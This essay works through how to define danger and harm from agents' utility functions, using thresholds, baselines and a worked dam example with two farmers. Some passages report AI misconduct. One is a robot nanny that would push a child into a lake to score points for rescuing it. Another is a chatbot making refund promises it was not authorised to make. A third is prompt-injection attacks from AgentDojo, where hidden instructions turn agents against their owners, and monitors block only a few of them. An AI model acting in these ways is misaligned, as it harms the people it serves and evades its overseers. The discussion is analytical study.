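# Defining danger and harm by the utility functions of interacting agents

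## What a definition of danger must specify

Danger depends on what might happen, so a rotten footbridge is dangerous even if nobody ever falls through it. One natural way to define danger exactly is to call a thing dangerous if it makes bad outcomes more likely, and to measure the danger by the size of the increase. The tools for this come mostly from decision theory, which studies how an agent (usually a person, but anything that can deliberate and act) should choose given its beliefs and values. Others come from risk analysis, in which engineers and regulators estimate what could go wrong and how badly.

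The proposal sounds complete, but it isn't. "Bad" means bad for someone, and "more likely" means more likely than in some other case. Written out for an action, with its gaps showing, it runs:

> An action is dangerous to ___ if, according to the probabilities of ___, it makes outcomes worse than ___ more likely than ___ would have.

When several agents act and several people are affected, a definition must also specify whose action caused the bad outcome and, if a single answer is needed, how to combine the separate answers for each person.

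### Filling the blanks

OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, classes an event with a negative impact as a risk and an event with a positive impact as an opportunity. A flood that drowns one farmer's seedlings and fills another's pond is therefore a risk to the first and an opportunity for the second. *An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology* (2025) defines risk as dependent on an aversion that some agent or group of agents has towards what may happen. The paper leaves open whether every risk needs such an agent, since a plant can die in a fire but has no aversions. A definition based on preferences is limited here, because it implies that burning a plant is dangerous to no one if nobody minds its death.

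A definition of danger must specify a threshold, the level below which an outcome counts as bad for an agent, because the same act can be harmless or very dangerous depending on where the threshold is set. *AI Safety* (2024) opens with the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher. If the bad outcome is "she falls", giving her the chalk adds no danger, because the probability of that outcome is 1 with or without it. If the bad outcome is "she falls from above ten feet", the chalk may raise its probability from almost 0 to almost 1.

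The choice of baseline, meaning whatever an action's results are compared with, can change the answer just as much. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) measures the difference an act makes as the probability of an outcome under that act minus its probability under another. Suppose Tom will die unless Bob gives up his own life. Compared with the sacrifice, Bob's doing nothing raises the probability of Tom's death by 1, the largest possible increase. People don't usually blame Bob for this, and it would be odd to call his inaction a danger to Tom. The paper handles the case by taking into account what Bob would lose under the alternative. Another remedy is to choose a baseline that demands less of Bob.

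A definition of danger must also specify how large the increase must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) discusses Robert Nozick's question of how small a probability of harm can be and still violate a person's rights. If any increase is enough, driving a car through a town wrongs everyone who lives there. Setting a minimum probability would avoid this, but Nozick found it hard to justify a minimum for harms that are merely possible in a tradition that sets none for harms that are certain, and counts even the theft of a pin as a violation. A measure of danger that comes in degrees partly avoids the problem, since it can rate driving past a house as very slightly dangerous, but whoever acts on the measure must still decide how much danger is too much.

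A definition of danger must also specify whose probabilities it uses, and they need not be those of the person in danger. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a man in Los Angeles whose mailbox had a rattlesnake in it. He would have said that reaching in was no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer, though they add that two rational observers with the same evidence must reach the same assessment. Ordinary usage tends to treat risk as more objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on risk observes that a person who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain, but runs no risk of poisoning because the species has no poison.

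The mailbox case is easier to handle when the two blanks are filled separately. The bite is bad by the man's preferences, while its probability comes from people who know more than he does. Expected utility theory doesn't require a particular source for the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* allows an agent's degrees of belief, objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. For danger, the evidence available before the action seems the best choice of the three. If we used the agent's own beliefs, a sufficiently ignorant agent would never be dangerous. Hindsight would give every outcome a probability of 1 or 0, so we couldn't distinguish having been in danger from having been harmed.

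### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

Decision theorists measure how good or bad outcomes are for an agent from the agent's preferences between gambles, which they call lotteries. An outcome is a result that the agent cares about, and a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. We can find out how much better she likes Bangkok by offering her a ticket that leads to Cardiff with some probability and otherwise to Amsterdam, and raising the probability until she is indifferent between the ticket and a sure trip to Bangkok. If she becomes indifferent at 3/4, then Bangkok has a value of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

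Numbers of this kind make up a utility function: they attach to outcomes in such a way that the agent's choices under uncertainty follow the highest expected number. The expected utility (EU) of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃ + …

Not every agent has a utility function. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent has one if her preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions. One condition is that she can compare any two options. Another is that her preferences aren't circular. Someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but prefers A to C, would trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay to trade C for A, ending with what she started with and less money. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of rational choice, though the Stanford Encyclopedia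 of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four standing challenges to it: infinite value, goods that can't be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

The traveller's 0 and 1 were a free choice. Put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, and Bangkok comes to 4, still three quarters of the way up. In general, take any utility function, multiply it by a positive number a and add any number b:

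new EU = p₁(au₁ + b) + p₂(au₂ + b) + … = a × (old EU) + b, since the probabilities sum to 1

new EU(X) − new EU(Y) = a × [old EU(X) − old EU(Y)]

Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each doesn't change which of two actions has the higher expected utility. Suppose rain has probability 0.6, and a walker gets a utility of 5 if she carries an umbrella, 0 if she leaves it behind and gets wet, and 10 if she leaves it behind and stays dry. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. Multiplying every utility by 10 and subtracting 100 changes these to −50 and −60. She still takes the umbrella, and the negative value doesn't mean that carrying it has become disastrous.

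The spacing between the values does carry information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that contains the umbrella example also uses the values 4, 2 and 8, which rank the outcomes in the same order. With these values, taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it.

A definition of danger can't treat every utility below zero as bad, because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, so a loss of ten has no size until the unit is specified. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of programs that learn by trial and reward, defines risk without a zero point. The user supplies a utility function, and an outcome counts as a risk if, in every case it covers, the same action in the same situation could have led to something better. Changing the zero point or the unit doesn't affect which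 outcomes count as risks. But the definition also counts winning second prize in a raffle as a risk, because the same ticket could have won first prize. This suggests that a definition of danger needs a threshold from outside the utility function.

According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the major variants of technological risk analysis all tie utility to some objective quantity and treat probability as a frequency or physical tendency. Deaths are the usual example of such a quantity. A count of deaths has a true zero and a natural unit, and two analysts can add their counts together. But by choosing this measure, the analyst has decided what matters, and a farmer who survives but loses everything else isn't counted.

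Adding utilities across people is a separate problem when the utilities are derived from preferences. Two travellers might give identical answers about every ticket, even though one would love to go to Cardiff and the other may only dislike it less than the alternatives. Their answers don't give their utilities a common unit, so adding the two requires a further assumption.

Preference may also be the wrong thing to measure. A father may prefer dying to letting his child die, so a rescue that kills him and saves the child is the better outcome by his own utility function. The burning house he runs into is still dangerous to him in any ordinary sense. The economist Amartya Sen suggested separate rankings for a person's narrow self-interest, her interests including sympathy for others, and her commitments. The narrow ranking often fits best when describing danger to a person, and a definition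 should state which ranking it uses.

### Danger, hazard, risk and harm

Everyday speakers use "risk" and "danger" interchangeably, as *Risk Ethics* notes. Specialists distinguish the two but disagree on what each means. When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it appointed a committee to define "risk". Stan Kaplan told the society's 1996 annual meeting that the committee worked for four years and then gave up, recommending that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly (quoted in *The Words of Risk Analysis*). The *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, written by a later committee (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018), deliberately gives seven definitions of risk.

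"Hazard" is the easiest term to define. It means a source of danger, whether or not anyone is near it. Kaplan and Garrick call the ocean a hazard, and say that the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in the liner Queen Elizabeth. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, split the risk from a hazard into the hazard itself, exposure to it and vulnerability to its effects. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using milder chemicals, exposure by being far from town, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing.

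"Risk" has at least five technical senses, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer), the cause of one (smoking), the event's probability, that probability multiplied by a measure of severity, or a decision in which the probabilities are known. The fourth sense is now standard in many fields. Danger, as the proposal defines it, is closest to the third, but it is an increase in the probability rather than the probability itself. The term also applies primarily to actions and only secondarily to things, so the ocean is dangerous only in the sense that many things one might do on it are dangerous.

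Each of these senses depends on somebody's values. Kaplan and Garrick analysed risk through three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Wall (2011), in *The Kaplan and Garrick Definition of Risk*, adds a fourth question about the decision maker's preferences and says that without an answer to it "there is no risk".

Danger is the threat of harm. Aven and colleagues define harm as physical or psychological injury or damage, and damage as the loss of something desirable. In terms of utility, harm is a loss that an agent suffers, relative to some baseline, because of an action. Danger can exist without harm, as when a drunk driver puts people at risk but gets home without hitting anyone.

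### A dam and two farmers

Governments once treated danger as either present or absent. The National Academies Press' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* gives the example of officials declaring a dam "unsafe", after which everyone expects them to act. But calling a dam "unsafe" leaves much unspecified when it affects two people in opposite ways, as in the following hypothetical case with invented numbers.

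A dam's controller must decide, before the season's weather is known, whether to hold the water back (H) or release it (R). Everyone agrees that the year will be wet with probability 0.2, normal with probability 0.5 and dry with probability 0.3. Ana farms downstream. Her fields flood if the controller releases water in a wet year and dry out if it holds water back in a dry year. Ben farms upstream and pumps from the reservoir, so a release hurts him most in a dry year, when little rain refills it. The controller's own objective is electricity, which depends on the action and not on the weather.

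| | Wet (0.2) | Normal (0.5) | Dry (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, hold | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Ana, release | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Ben, hold | 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Ben, release | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| Electricity, hold | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Electricity, release | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The expected utilities are:

- Ana, hold: 0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 52
- Ana, release: 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 = 63
- Ben, hold: 0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74
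- Ben, release: 0.2 × 80 + 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 57

On these averages, Ana does better if the controller releases the water, and Ben does better if the controller holds it. The controller releases it because its own average is 90 for releasing and 40 for holding.

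## Deciding whose utility function counts and where bad begins

On average Ana gains from a release, but in a wet year it floods her fields, and her average of 63 doesn't show this. To measure danger we need to separate the bad outcomes from the rest and ask how likely they are. That takes a threshold for each agent. With a for the action, b for the baseline, uᵢ for the utility of agent i and tᵢ for i's threshold, the definition is:

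danger of a to i = P(uᵢ < tᵢ, given a) − P(uᵢ < tᵢ, given b)

The result lies between −1 and +1. It is positive if the action makes a bad outcome for i more likely than the baseline would, and negative if it makes one less likely.

If holding the water is the baseline and both farmers' thresholds are 30, a release slightly protects Ana and endangers Ben. Ana falls below 30 after a release only in a wet year, with probability 0.2, and after a hold only in a dry year, with probability 0.3. The danger to her from a release is therefore 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Ben falls below 30 after a release only in a dry year, with probability 0.3, and never after a hold, so the danger to him is 0.3 − 0 = +0.3.

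The controller can also be in danger. If its threshold is 50, holding always leaves it below the threshold, at 40, and releasing never does. With releasing as the baseline, holding has a danger of +1 to the controller, the maximum possible.

So we can't say whether releasing the water is dangerous without specifying for whom. If an act is dangerous whenever it endangers anybody, then both of the controller's options are dangerous, since holding the water makes a bad year more likely for Ana. To add up the figures, we would have to make a further assumption about how one agent's bad outcomes compare with another's. The definition measures how likely a bad outcome is, not how severe, so the controller's +1 is more than three times Ben's +0.3 even though the controller stands to lose some electricity and Ben most of a harvest.

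### Setting the threshold

The zero of Ana's utility function is arbitrary, so the function alone doesn't determine which of her outcomes are bad, and the threshold has to move with the scale. If we subtract 100 from all her utilities but leave the threshold at 30, every outcome of either action falls below it and the danger of a release changes from −0.1 to 0. Moving the threshold to −70 restores the original value. It is safer to tie the threshold to an outcome than to a number. For example, we could choose the harvest that would just pay Ana's debts and look up its utility on whatever scale we are using.

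Suppose that harvest has a utility of 30, and the harvest that would just feed her family has a utility of 15. With the threshold at 15, a release puts her below it in a wet year and a hold never does, so the danger changes from −0.1 to +0.2. Both figures are correct. A release makes it less likely that Ana will default on her debts and more likely that her family will go hungry. Whether to call it dangerous to her depends on which of those we had in mind, and that is a further judgement. Other thresholds give other answers:

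| Threshold | Danger of a release to Ana | Danger of a release to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 30 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 65 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 75 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

Ben does at least as well after a hold as after a release in every kind of weather, so his figure is never negative, and the threshold affects only the size of the danger. Ana does better after a release in some weather and worse in other weather, so the threshold can change whether a release counts as dangerous for her.

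*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) classes an undesired outcome as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, and adds that the cost must be high enough "in some human sense". *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) repeats the condition. Neither definition gives a number for the threshold. Sometimes there is a natural threshold, such as bankruptcy when insurers calculate the probability of ruin. A threshold can also be based on custom. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) considers a waiter in a country where diners usually tip 20%, and sets his default utility, the level he can normally expect, at 0.2.

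The waiter's case also shows that a threshold can be out of reach. In one variant, the best tip he could have received had a utility of only 0.05, and Alice left him $1, which had a utility of 0.01. *Quantifying Harm* puts the harm at 0.04 rather than 0.19, because it measures from the lower of the default and the alternative outcome. The subtraction in the definition of danger has a similar effect. If we set Ana's threshold at 90, both actions are certain to leave her below it, so a release adds no danger.

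People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the threshold. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) say that an event causes harm if it causes an agent's utility to be lower than a default utility, and they regard disagreement about the default as a feature of their definition. On this account, when people argue over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life, they are arguing about the right default. That seems a fair description of the dispute, and it helps to know that more medical evidence won't settle it, though the definition doesn't tell us who is right.

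Although the utilities are their own, an agent shouldn't be the only one who sets the threshold that protects them when it will influence somebody else's decision. If Ben alone set his threshold, he could announce that anything under 75 is intolerable to him and raise the danger of a release from +0.3 to +0.5 without any change to his farm.

### Doing without utilities

The calculations above use utilities only to sort outcomes into those below the threshold and those at or above it. If we squared all of Ana's utilities and her threshold, every figure in her column would stay the same. So defining danger strictly requires only a ranking of outcomes and a threshold, not a utility function, and the ranking could come from something other than the preferences of the person in danger.

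The most familiar alternative is a fixed list of harms, such as death and injury. The proposal for the European Union's AI Act, which Beckers and colleagues quote, classes a system as high-risk if its intended use seriously threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. An inspector can count deaths without asking anyone what they prefer. A list can also cover victims that have no preferences, such as a plant that burns when nobody cares about it.

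But a list of death and injury alone would leave out Ben's lost crop. If we added "loss of livelihood", we would have to decide how much of a harvest a farmer must lose before it counts, which is the threshold problem again. Some items on a list are also not always bad. A surgeon's incision is an injury, and most lists need an exception for it that mentions the patient's interests or consent. Beckers and colleagues count over 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the proposed Act, and the European Commission reported that stakeholders wanted a definition of the word.

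A second alternative is an objective account of well-being, on which things such as friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon calls these "substantive goods". This account is attractive for defining danger because people adapt to bad conditions. If Ben had grown so used to poverty that he no longer minded a failed crop, a definition based on his preferences would imply that a release was no danger to him, while an objective account would not.

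In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi argues that such accounts leave out the reason the goods are good. Friendship is valuable to us, he says, because we want company, and it would have no value in itself for creatures that didn't. He imagines Peter, who could become a good mathematician or a good historian and chooses history. An observer might rightly say that Peter has overestimated his chances of a job or misjudged how long his interest will last. But if the observer says that mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, and Peter doesn't care about that, Harsanyi thinks no rational argument could show that Peter ought to have chosen differently.

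This seems too quick, because a defender of objective goods can say that something might be good for Peter even though no argument would persuade him of it. But the dispute matters less for judging danger than for judging careers. Harsanyi thinks that people's basic desires are remarkably similar, and nearly everyone wants to avoid starving or losing a leg. If the threshold for a bad outcome is low, the two accounts will usually put the same outcomes below it. They diverge when the threshold is high enough for a merely disappointing life to count as bad.

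The third alternative is to look at what an agent can do instead of what it wants. On this view, an outcome is bad if it takes away options or abilities that nearly any goal requires, such as sight, money or freedom of movement. We can apply this test to a stranger whose goals we don't know, which is one reason some designers penalize artificial agents for reducing other people's options.

People value the same ability very differently, however. Harsanyi retells a story about Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to being unable to think clearly. Harsanyi expects that most patients would keep taking the drugs, accepting less clarity for less pain. Counting options doesn't help either, because losing the only road to the hospital is worse than losing a dozen footpaths, and we can judge that only if we know how much people want to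 reach the places they lead to. "Nearly any goal" therefore means the goals that the analyst thinks people are likely to have, so this account replaces one person's utility function with a rough average over many.

### Users, owners and bystanders

The natural utility function to use is usually that of the agent who would suffer. But a toddler who wants to chase a ball into the road is in danger whatever the toddler prefers, and Beckers and colleagues allow a parent's utility function to replace a child's. So a definition sometimes has to name both the person in danger and the person whose utility function determines what is bad for them.

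Deciding whose utility function counts is harder when a machine acts on somebody's behalf. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) proves its results about harmful decisions for the user's utility function and gives the decision-making program a separate objective, because a program can score well on its own objective and still harm its user.

The owner is another candidate. Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, define the owner of an AI agent as whoever deploys it, gives it access to resources and is accountable for what it does. The agent's actions cause owner-harm if they meet two conditions:

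- the owner's utility is lower after the actions than it was before
- at least one of the actions caused the change

This defines harm, not danger, because it contains no probabilities. It also has no separate threshold, so a loss of one cent counts as harm. To measure danger, we could set the threshold at the owner's utility before the agent acts and ask how likely the agent is to leave the owner below it.

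Zhang and Jiang list eight kinds of owner-harm, including leaked passwords, destroyed files and unauthorised actions. As an example of an unauthorised action, they cite an Air Canada chatbot that committed the airline to refund terms it had not approved. This harmed the airline, which was the chatbot's owner, but presumably appealed to the passenger, who was its user. If we defined harm by the utility function of only one of them, we would miss the promise's effect on the other.

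Owners also differ from one another. Zhang and Jiang point out that forwarding an email to an outside address is harmless if the owner trusts that address and harmful if not. A checker given only the action can't distinguish the two cases. To see how much this matters, they tested a program that screens an agent's actions before the agent carries them out. It caught all 176 harmful cases in AgentHarm, a set of tests in which someone tries to use an agent against third parties. On AgentDojo, where attackers hide instructions in an agent's data to turn it against the people it works for, the program blocked 4 of 27 attacks.

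The email example still holds, but the test gives only limited evidence that checkers fail because they lack the owner's point of view. An ordinary language model with no special training for the task caught 62.7% of the harmful cases in the first set and 59.3% in the second. Zhang and Jiang conclude that harm to owners isn't inherently harder to detect, and that the first program did badly because its fixed rules covered the wrong tools.

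A general definition of danger has to include third parties as well as users and owners. Suppose the dam's controller is a program that the electricity company owns and one of its engineers uses. A release gives the company 90 in every kind of weather, and the engineer has no reason to object. Ana and Ben are bystanders, so if we counted only users and owners, a release that ruins Ben would not be a danger to anyone.

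### Objectives and interests

The remaining candidate is the artificial agent itself. The definition applies easily to the controller and gives a danger of +1 for holding the water. If the controller is a person whose wages depend on electricity sales, this describes a real threat. If it is a program, the figure means that the program is certain to score below 50, and it isn't clear that this is bad for anyone except the company.

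Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, give a starker example of the problem, a robot nanny whose utility function scores each state of the world between −1 and 1. A child in the water scores −0.2, a rescued child scores 0.5, and a child left alone scores 0. A robot that maximises its score will therefore push the child into a lake if it is confident that it can rescue the child. If the robot's threshold is set at 0.3, leaving the child safely on the bank has a danger of +1 to the robot, but nobody would take that as a reason to let it push the child in.

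Yun and colleagues try to correct the robot's behaviour by scoring whole sequences of events. Averaging the scores doesn't work, because a single rescue averages 0.15 and so does a sequence in which the robot rescues the child, pushes it back in and rescues it again. A measure that subtracts points for blame gives the single rescue 0 and the longer sequence −0.1. This gives the robot less reason to push the child, but the robot still has nothing to lose.

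We need to distinguish an objective, which describes what a machine does, from an interest, something that can go well or badly for it. Harsanyi says modern economists treat a utility function as a convenient mathematical representation of preferences. Fitting one to an agent's choices helps predict those choices, but it doesn't show that anything matters to the agent.

Even a person's true preferences can differ from the utility function that describes their behaviour. Harsanyi gives the example of neurotics who wash their hands very often. We could describe their behaviour by a utility function that puts a high value on washing, but he says they wash from an inner compulsion, against their true preferences. We can hardly use behaviour to decide whether a program wants anything if it doesn't settle what a person wants.

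Whether an artificial agent can have interests depends on the account of well-being. If only experience matters, the agent must be able to feel. We credit other people with feelings largely because they are made as we are and behave as we do, but a program may share only the behaviour. If satisfied preferences matter, the agent must have preferences in a sense that excludes a compulsive hand-washer's urge to wash. A list of harms to persons excludes machines from the start, without settling whether they can have interests.

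Until there is better evidence that a program has interests, the analysis should treat its objective as a cause of danger rather than as something that can be endangered. The controller's preference for electricity explains why it will release the water, so Ben has good reason to want to know about it.

### Mistaken preferences

People can want things that are bad for them. Harsanyi imagines Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment and medicine B is quite ineffective, but Ron believes B is better and asks for it. Harsanyi distinguishes Ron's actual preferences from his informed preferences, which are those he would have if he had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi says that utility should represent informed preferences in welfare economics and ethics.

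A definition of danger can deal with Ron more simply. He assigns utilities to recovering and to staying ill, and he knows which he prefers, but he is wrong about the probabilities. If the definition takes its probabilities from the evidence instead of from Ron, then giving him B when A is available is dangerous to him, whatever he asks for. Many apparently mistaken preferences are likewise about means rather than ends, so good probabilities correct them without any change to the utility function.

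Someone still has to judge the evidence, and Harsanyi admits that two observers with different information will attribute different informed preferences to the same person. Ron, using the best information he has, will find that his informed preferences are the same as his actual ones.

Mistakes about ends raise a different problem from mistakes about means. In *On Preferences and Promises*, the philosopher Donald Regan (1985) accepts that Jones's wish to go to Chicago is misguided if he only wants to see his friend Brown, who has moved to Los Angeles. But suppose that an adult wants artistic achievement for its own sake, and acquired the desire through a childhood misunderstanding about how to please her parents. Regan asks why we should satisfy the preferences she would have after correcting the error instead of the ones she actually has.

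Regan gives two answers to the claim that the person would be happier with her corrected preferences. First, she might not be happier, because careful thought could replace desires she can satisfy with desires she can't. Second, the claim is relevant only if happiness is what matters, and people adopted the preference theory because they thought something other than happiness mattered.

Regan's objection seems right, and it suggests leaving people's ends alone when we measure danger to them. But we can accept it without siding with every urge. Harsanyi discusses a drug addict who decides, after careful reflection, that he would be better off without the drug, but can't resist it. He already wants to stop, and he may prove it by looking for medical help. When a person's actual preferences conflict, we can choose the one he endorses on reflection without inventing a better-informed version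 of him.

Whether the drug is dangerous to him is a separate question from whether anyone may take it away. Harsanyi would allow coercion only to prevent utterly intolerable damage to the person himself or serious damage to innocent bystanders.

### Malicious preferences

Now suppose Ben resents Ana and loses 45 points of utility whenever she gets 70 or more. After a hold he gets 35 in a wet year, 80 in a normal year and 60 in a dry year. After a release he gets 80, 25 and −25. With his threshold still at 30, the danger of a release to him rises from +0.3 to +0.8. The extra 0.5 is the probability of a normal year, when his own farm would do well enough and he would fall below the threshold only because he resents Ana's doing better.

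Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility, the total by which he wanted to judge moral rules, even if a person would still have them after learning all the facts. He thought that morality rests on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. He still counted the spiteful person as a member of the moral community and excluded only the hostile part of his personality. Giving hostile preferences less weight would not be enough, since a large enough crowd of ill-wishers could still outweigh their victim.

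The exclusion requires information that a utility function doesn't contain. Goodin (2010) observes in *Laundering preferences* that if we look only at utilities, we can't distinguish the gain to a starving person who gets more food from the gain to a sadist who gets his way. Ben might dislike Ana's good harvests because he hates her, or because they lower the price of his own crop. The second reason is ordinary self-interest, but Ben's utilities could be the same in either case.

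It also isn't obvious that we should ignore bad motives completely. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne points out that almost everyone has some suspect attitudes, so ignoring the welfare that depends on them means ignoring things people care about. But he also thinks taking this welfare at face value gives it too much influence. *Individual preferences and social justice* treats this difficulty as a reason to doubt Harsanyi's whole approach, and asks why judgements of justice can't rest on individual preferences alone.

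Harsanyi originally kept altruistic preferences, but the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving out all "external" preferences, meaning preferences about what other people get, even kind ones. Otherwise, he argued, a person's prospects would depend on how much other people liked him, and the preferences of the well-liked would in effect count twice. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that ignoring a person's external preferences means counting that person for less than everyone else. Harsanyi later came to agree with Dworkin.

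At the dam, Dworkin's rule has the advantage of keeping Ben's sympathy for Ana from hiding the danger to his own farm. Suppose Ben is fond of Ana and loses 45 points whenever she falls below 30. In a dry year he now gets 20 after a release, because his own crop fails, and 15 after a hold, because hers does. Both are below his threshold, so the danger a release poses to him drops from +0.3 to 0. This result would stand under Harsanyi's original rule, which removes spite but keeps sympathy. Dworkin's rule leaves out both, so Ben's figure returns to +0.3, and the danger a hold poses to Ana still appears in her own figure.

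A measure that leaves out both counts a child's death as bad for the parents only through its effects on their health or income. Few people would accept that as a full account of what the parents would lose. It may be acceptable if the measure counts the danger to the child separately, as long as nobody mistakes the parents' figure for everything they care about.

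## Combining the probability of an outcome with its severity

With Ana's threshold at 30, the danger to her of a release is −0.1. But a flood after a release leaves her with a utility of 10, while a drought after a hold leaves her with 20. If the flood left her with −1,000 instead, the danger would still be −0.1.

If we judged the controller only by this figure, it would gain nothing by making Ana's floods shallower unless it could bring her up to 30, and it could improve its record by replacing frequent small failures with rare ruinous ones.

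### Measures that count severity

One remedy is to average how far Ana falls. The expected shortfall of an action is the average amount by which its outcomes fall below the threshold, with zero for every outcome at or above it:

expected shortfall = p₁ × max(0, t − u₁) + p₂ × max(0, t − u₂) + …

For Ana this is 0.3 × 10 = 3 after a hold and 0.2 × 20 = 4 after a release, so the release now looks worse for her. It looks better again when measured by the expected loss of utility, which is the baseline's expected utility minus the action's. That loss is 52 − 63 = −11, a gain of 11.

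We could also look only at the worst part of the range of outcomes, known as the tail. In the worst fifth of cases after a release, the year is wet and Ana gets 10. In the worst fifth after a hold, it is dry and she gets 20. (Banks often use the name "expected shortfall" for a tail average like this one. Here it always means a shortfall below a threshold.)

| Measure for Ana | Hold | Release | Better for her |
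|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of falling below 30 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Release |
| Expected shortfall below 30 | 3 | 4 | Hold |
| Expected utility | 52 | 63 | Release |
| Average over the worst 20% of cases | 20 | 10 | Hold |
| Average over the worst 30% of cases | 20 | 30 | Release |

The probability of falling below a threshold suits all-or-nothing outcomes, such as a bridge collapsing or a firm going bankrupt.

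Expected shortfall suits cases where it matters how far an outcome falls below the threshold, but it requires a true utility function, not just a ranking of outcomes. If we cubed all of Ana's utilities and her threshold, the ranking and every probability would stay the same, but her expected shortfall would be 5,700 after a hold and 5,200 after a release, reversing the verdict. Expected shortfall also ignores gains. *Quantifying Harm* describes a patient who can stay on a medicine with a utility of 0.5 or have surgery, which either cures him (utility 1) or kills him (utility 0). If he is used to the medicine and we set the threshold at 0.5, any chance of dying makes surgery the worse choice by this measure. The paper presents this as an advantage, because one shouldn't risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. That is reasonable if the operation often kills, but most people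 would want the cure if it killed one patient in a thousand.

Expected loss of utility suits someone choosing for herself. Utilities derived from choices between lotteries already include her caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who values an even chance of €100 at only €30, which means that €30 has half the utility of €100 for her. If Ana dreads gambling with her harvest, her utilities already reflect that before we average them. As a measure of danger, though, expected loss is flawed because it lets gains cancel losses. A good enough chance of gold can make crossing a glacier sensible for a prospector without making the glacier any safer.

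The same encyclopedia entry describes another objection, about disasters. Suppose we must choose between a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die and a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who values deaths equally and adds them up must choose the risk of the larger disaster. Someone who thinks fifty deaths together are more than fifty times as bad as one can avoid this result by using a different utility function. The objection therefore applies mainly to analysts who measure severity by counting deaths.

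Tail measures suit people who must get through the bad years regardless of the good ones, such as the designers of a dam wall. The weakness of these measures is that somebody must choose how many cases count as the tail. For Ana, holding is better if the tail is less than 24% of cases, and releasing is better if it is more. If the tail includes only the worst case, probability becomes irrelevant, and holding would be better for her even if floods happened once in a billion years.

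Economists have often used the standard deviation, which is how widely results spread around their average, to measure risk. Harry Markowitz introduced this use in the 1950s for investments. The standard deviation of Ana's results is about 22 after a hold and 27 after a release. But if a release gave her 180 in a normal year instead of 80, the figure for a release would rise to 70, even though no bad outcome would be more likely or more severe.

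It seems best to report danger as both a probability and an expected shortfall. Ana would then learn that a release gives her fewer bad years but worse ones, and she could decide which matters more to her. She can use her expected utility to answer the separate question of whether the release is worth the danger.

### Official definitions of risk

Official definitions of risk include both probability and severity but leave open how to combine them. *Electropedia*, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". It takes this definition from the 1999 edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises people who write safety standards. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear in the European Commission's online text *Article 3*, and the EU's General Product Safety Regulation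 of 2023 both use nearly the same wording.

None of these texts defines "combination" as multiplication, and regulators could combine probability with severity in ways that rank Ana's risks differently. A regulator who multiplies them gets 0.3 × 10 = 3 for a hold and 0.2 × 20 = 4 for a release, so the release is riskier. A regulator who compares probabilities first and uses severity only to break ties would find the hold riskier. The definitions refer only to harm, so on a natural reading a regulator can't offset Ana's flood against her better harvests in other years. This makes the definitions closer to expected shortfall than to expected loss of utility.

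Many specialists define risk as the probability of an outcome multiplied by its severity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 introduced this sense of "risk" into risk analysis, and some analysts now accept no other. Ordinary speakers don't seem to use the word this way. *Varieties of Risk* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2020) points out that on this definition an air passenger should say that the risk of the plane crashing is greater than the risk of sitting next to someone irritating. A crash is so much worse that its probability multiplied by its severity could easily be larger, but the statement would mislead anyone who heard it.

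### Losing value and losing expected value

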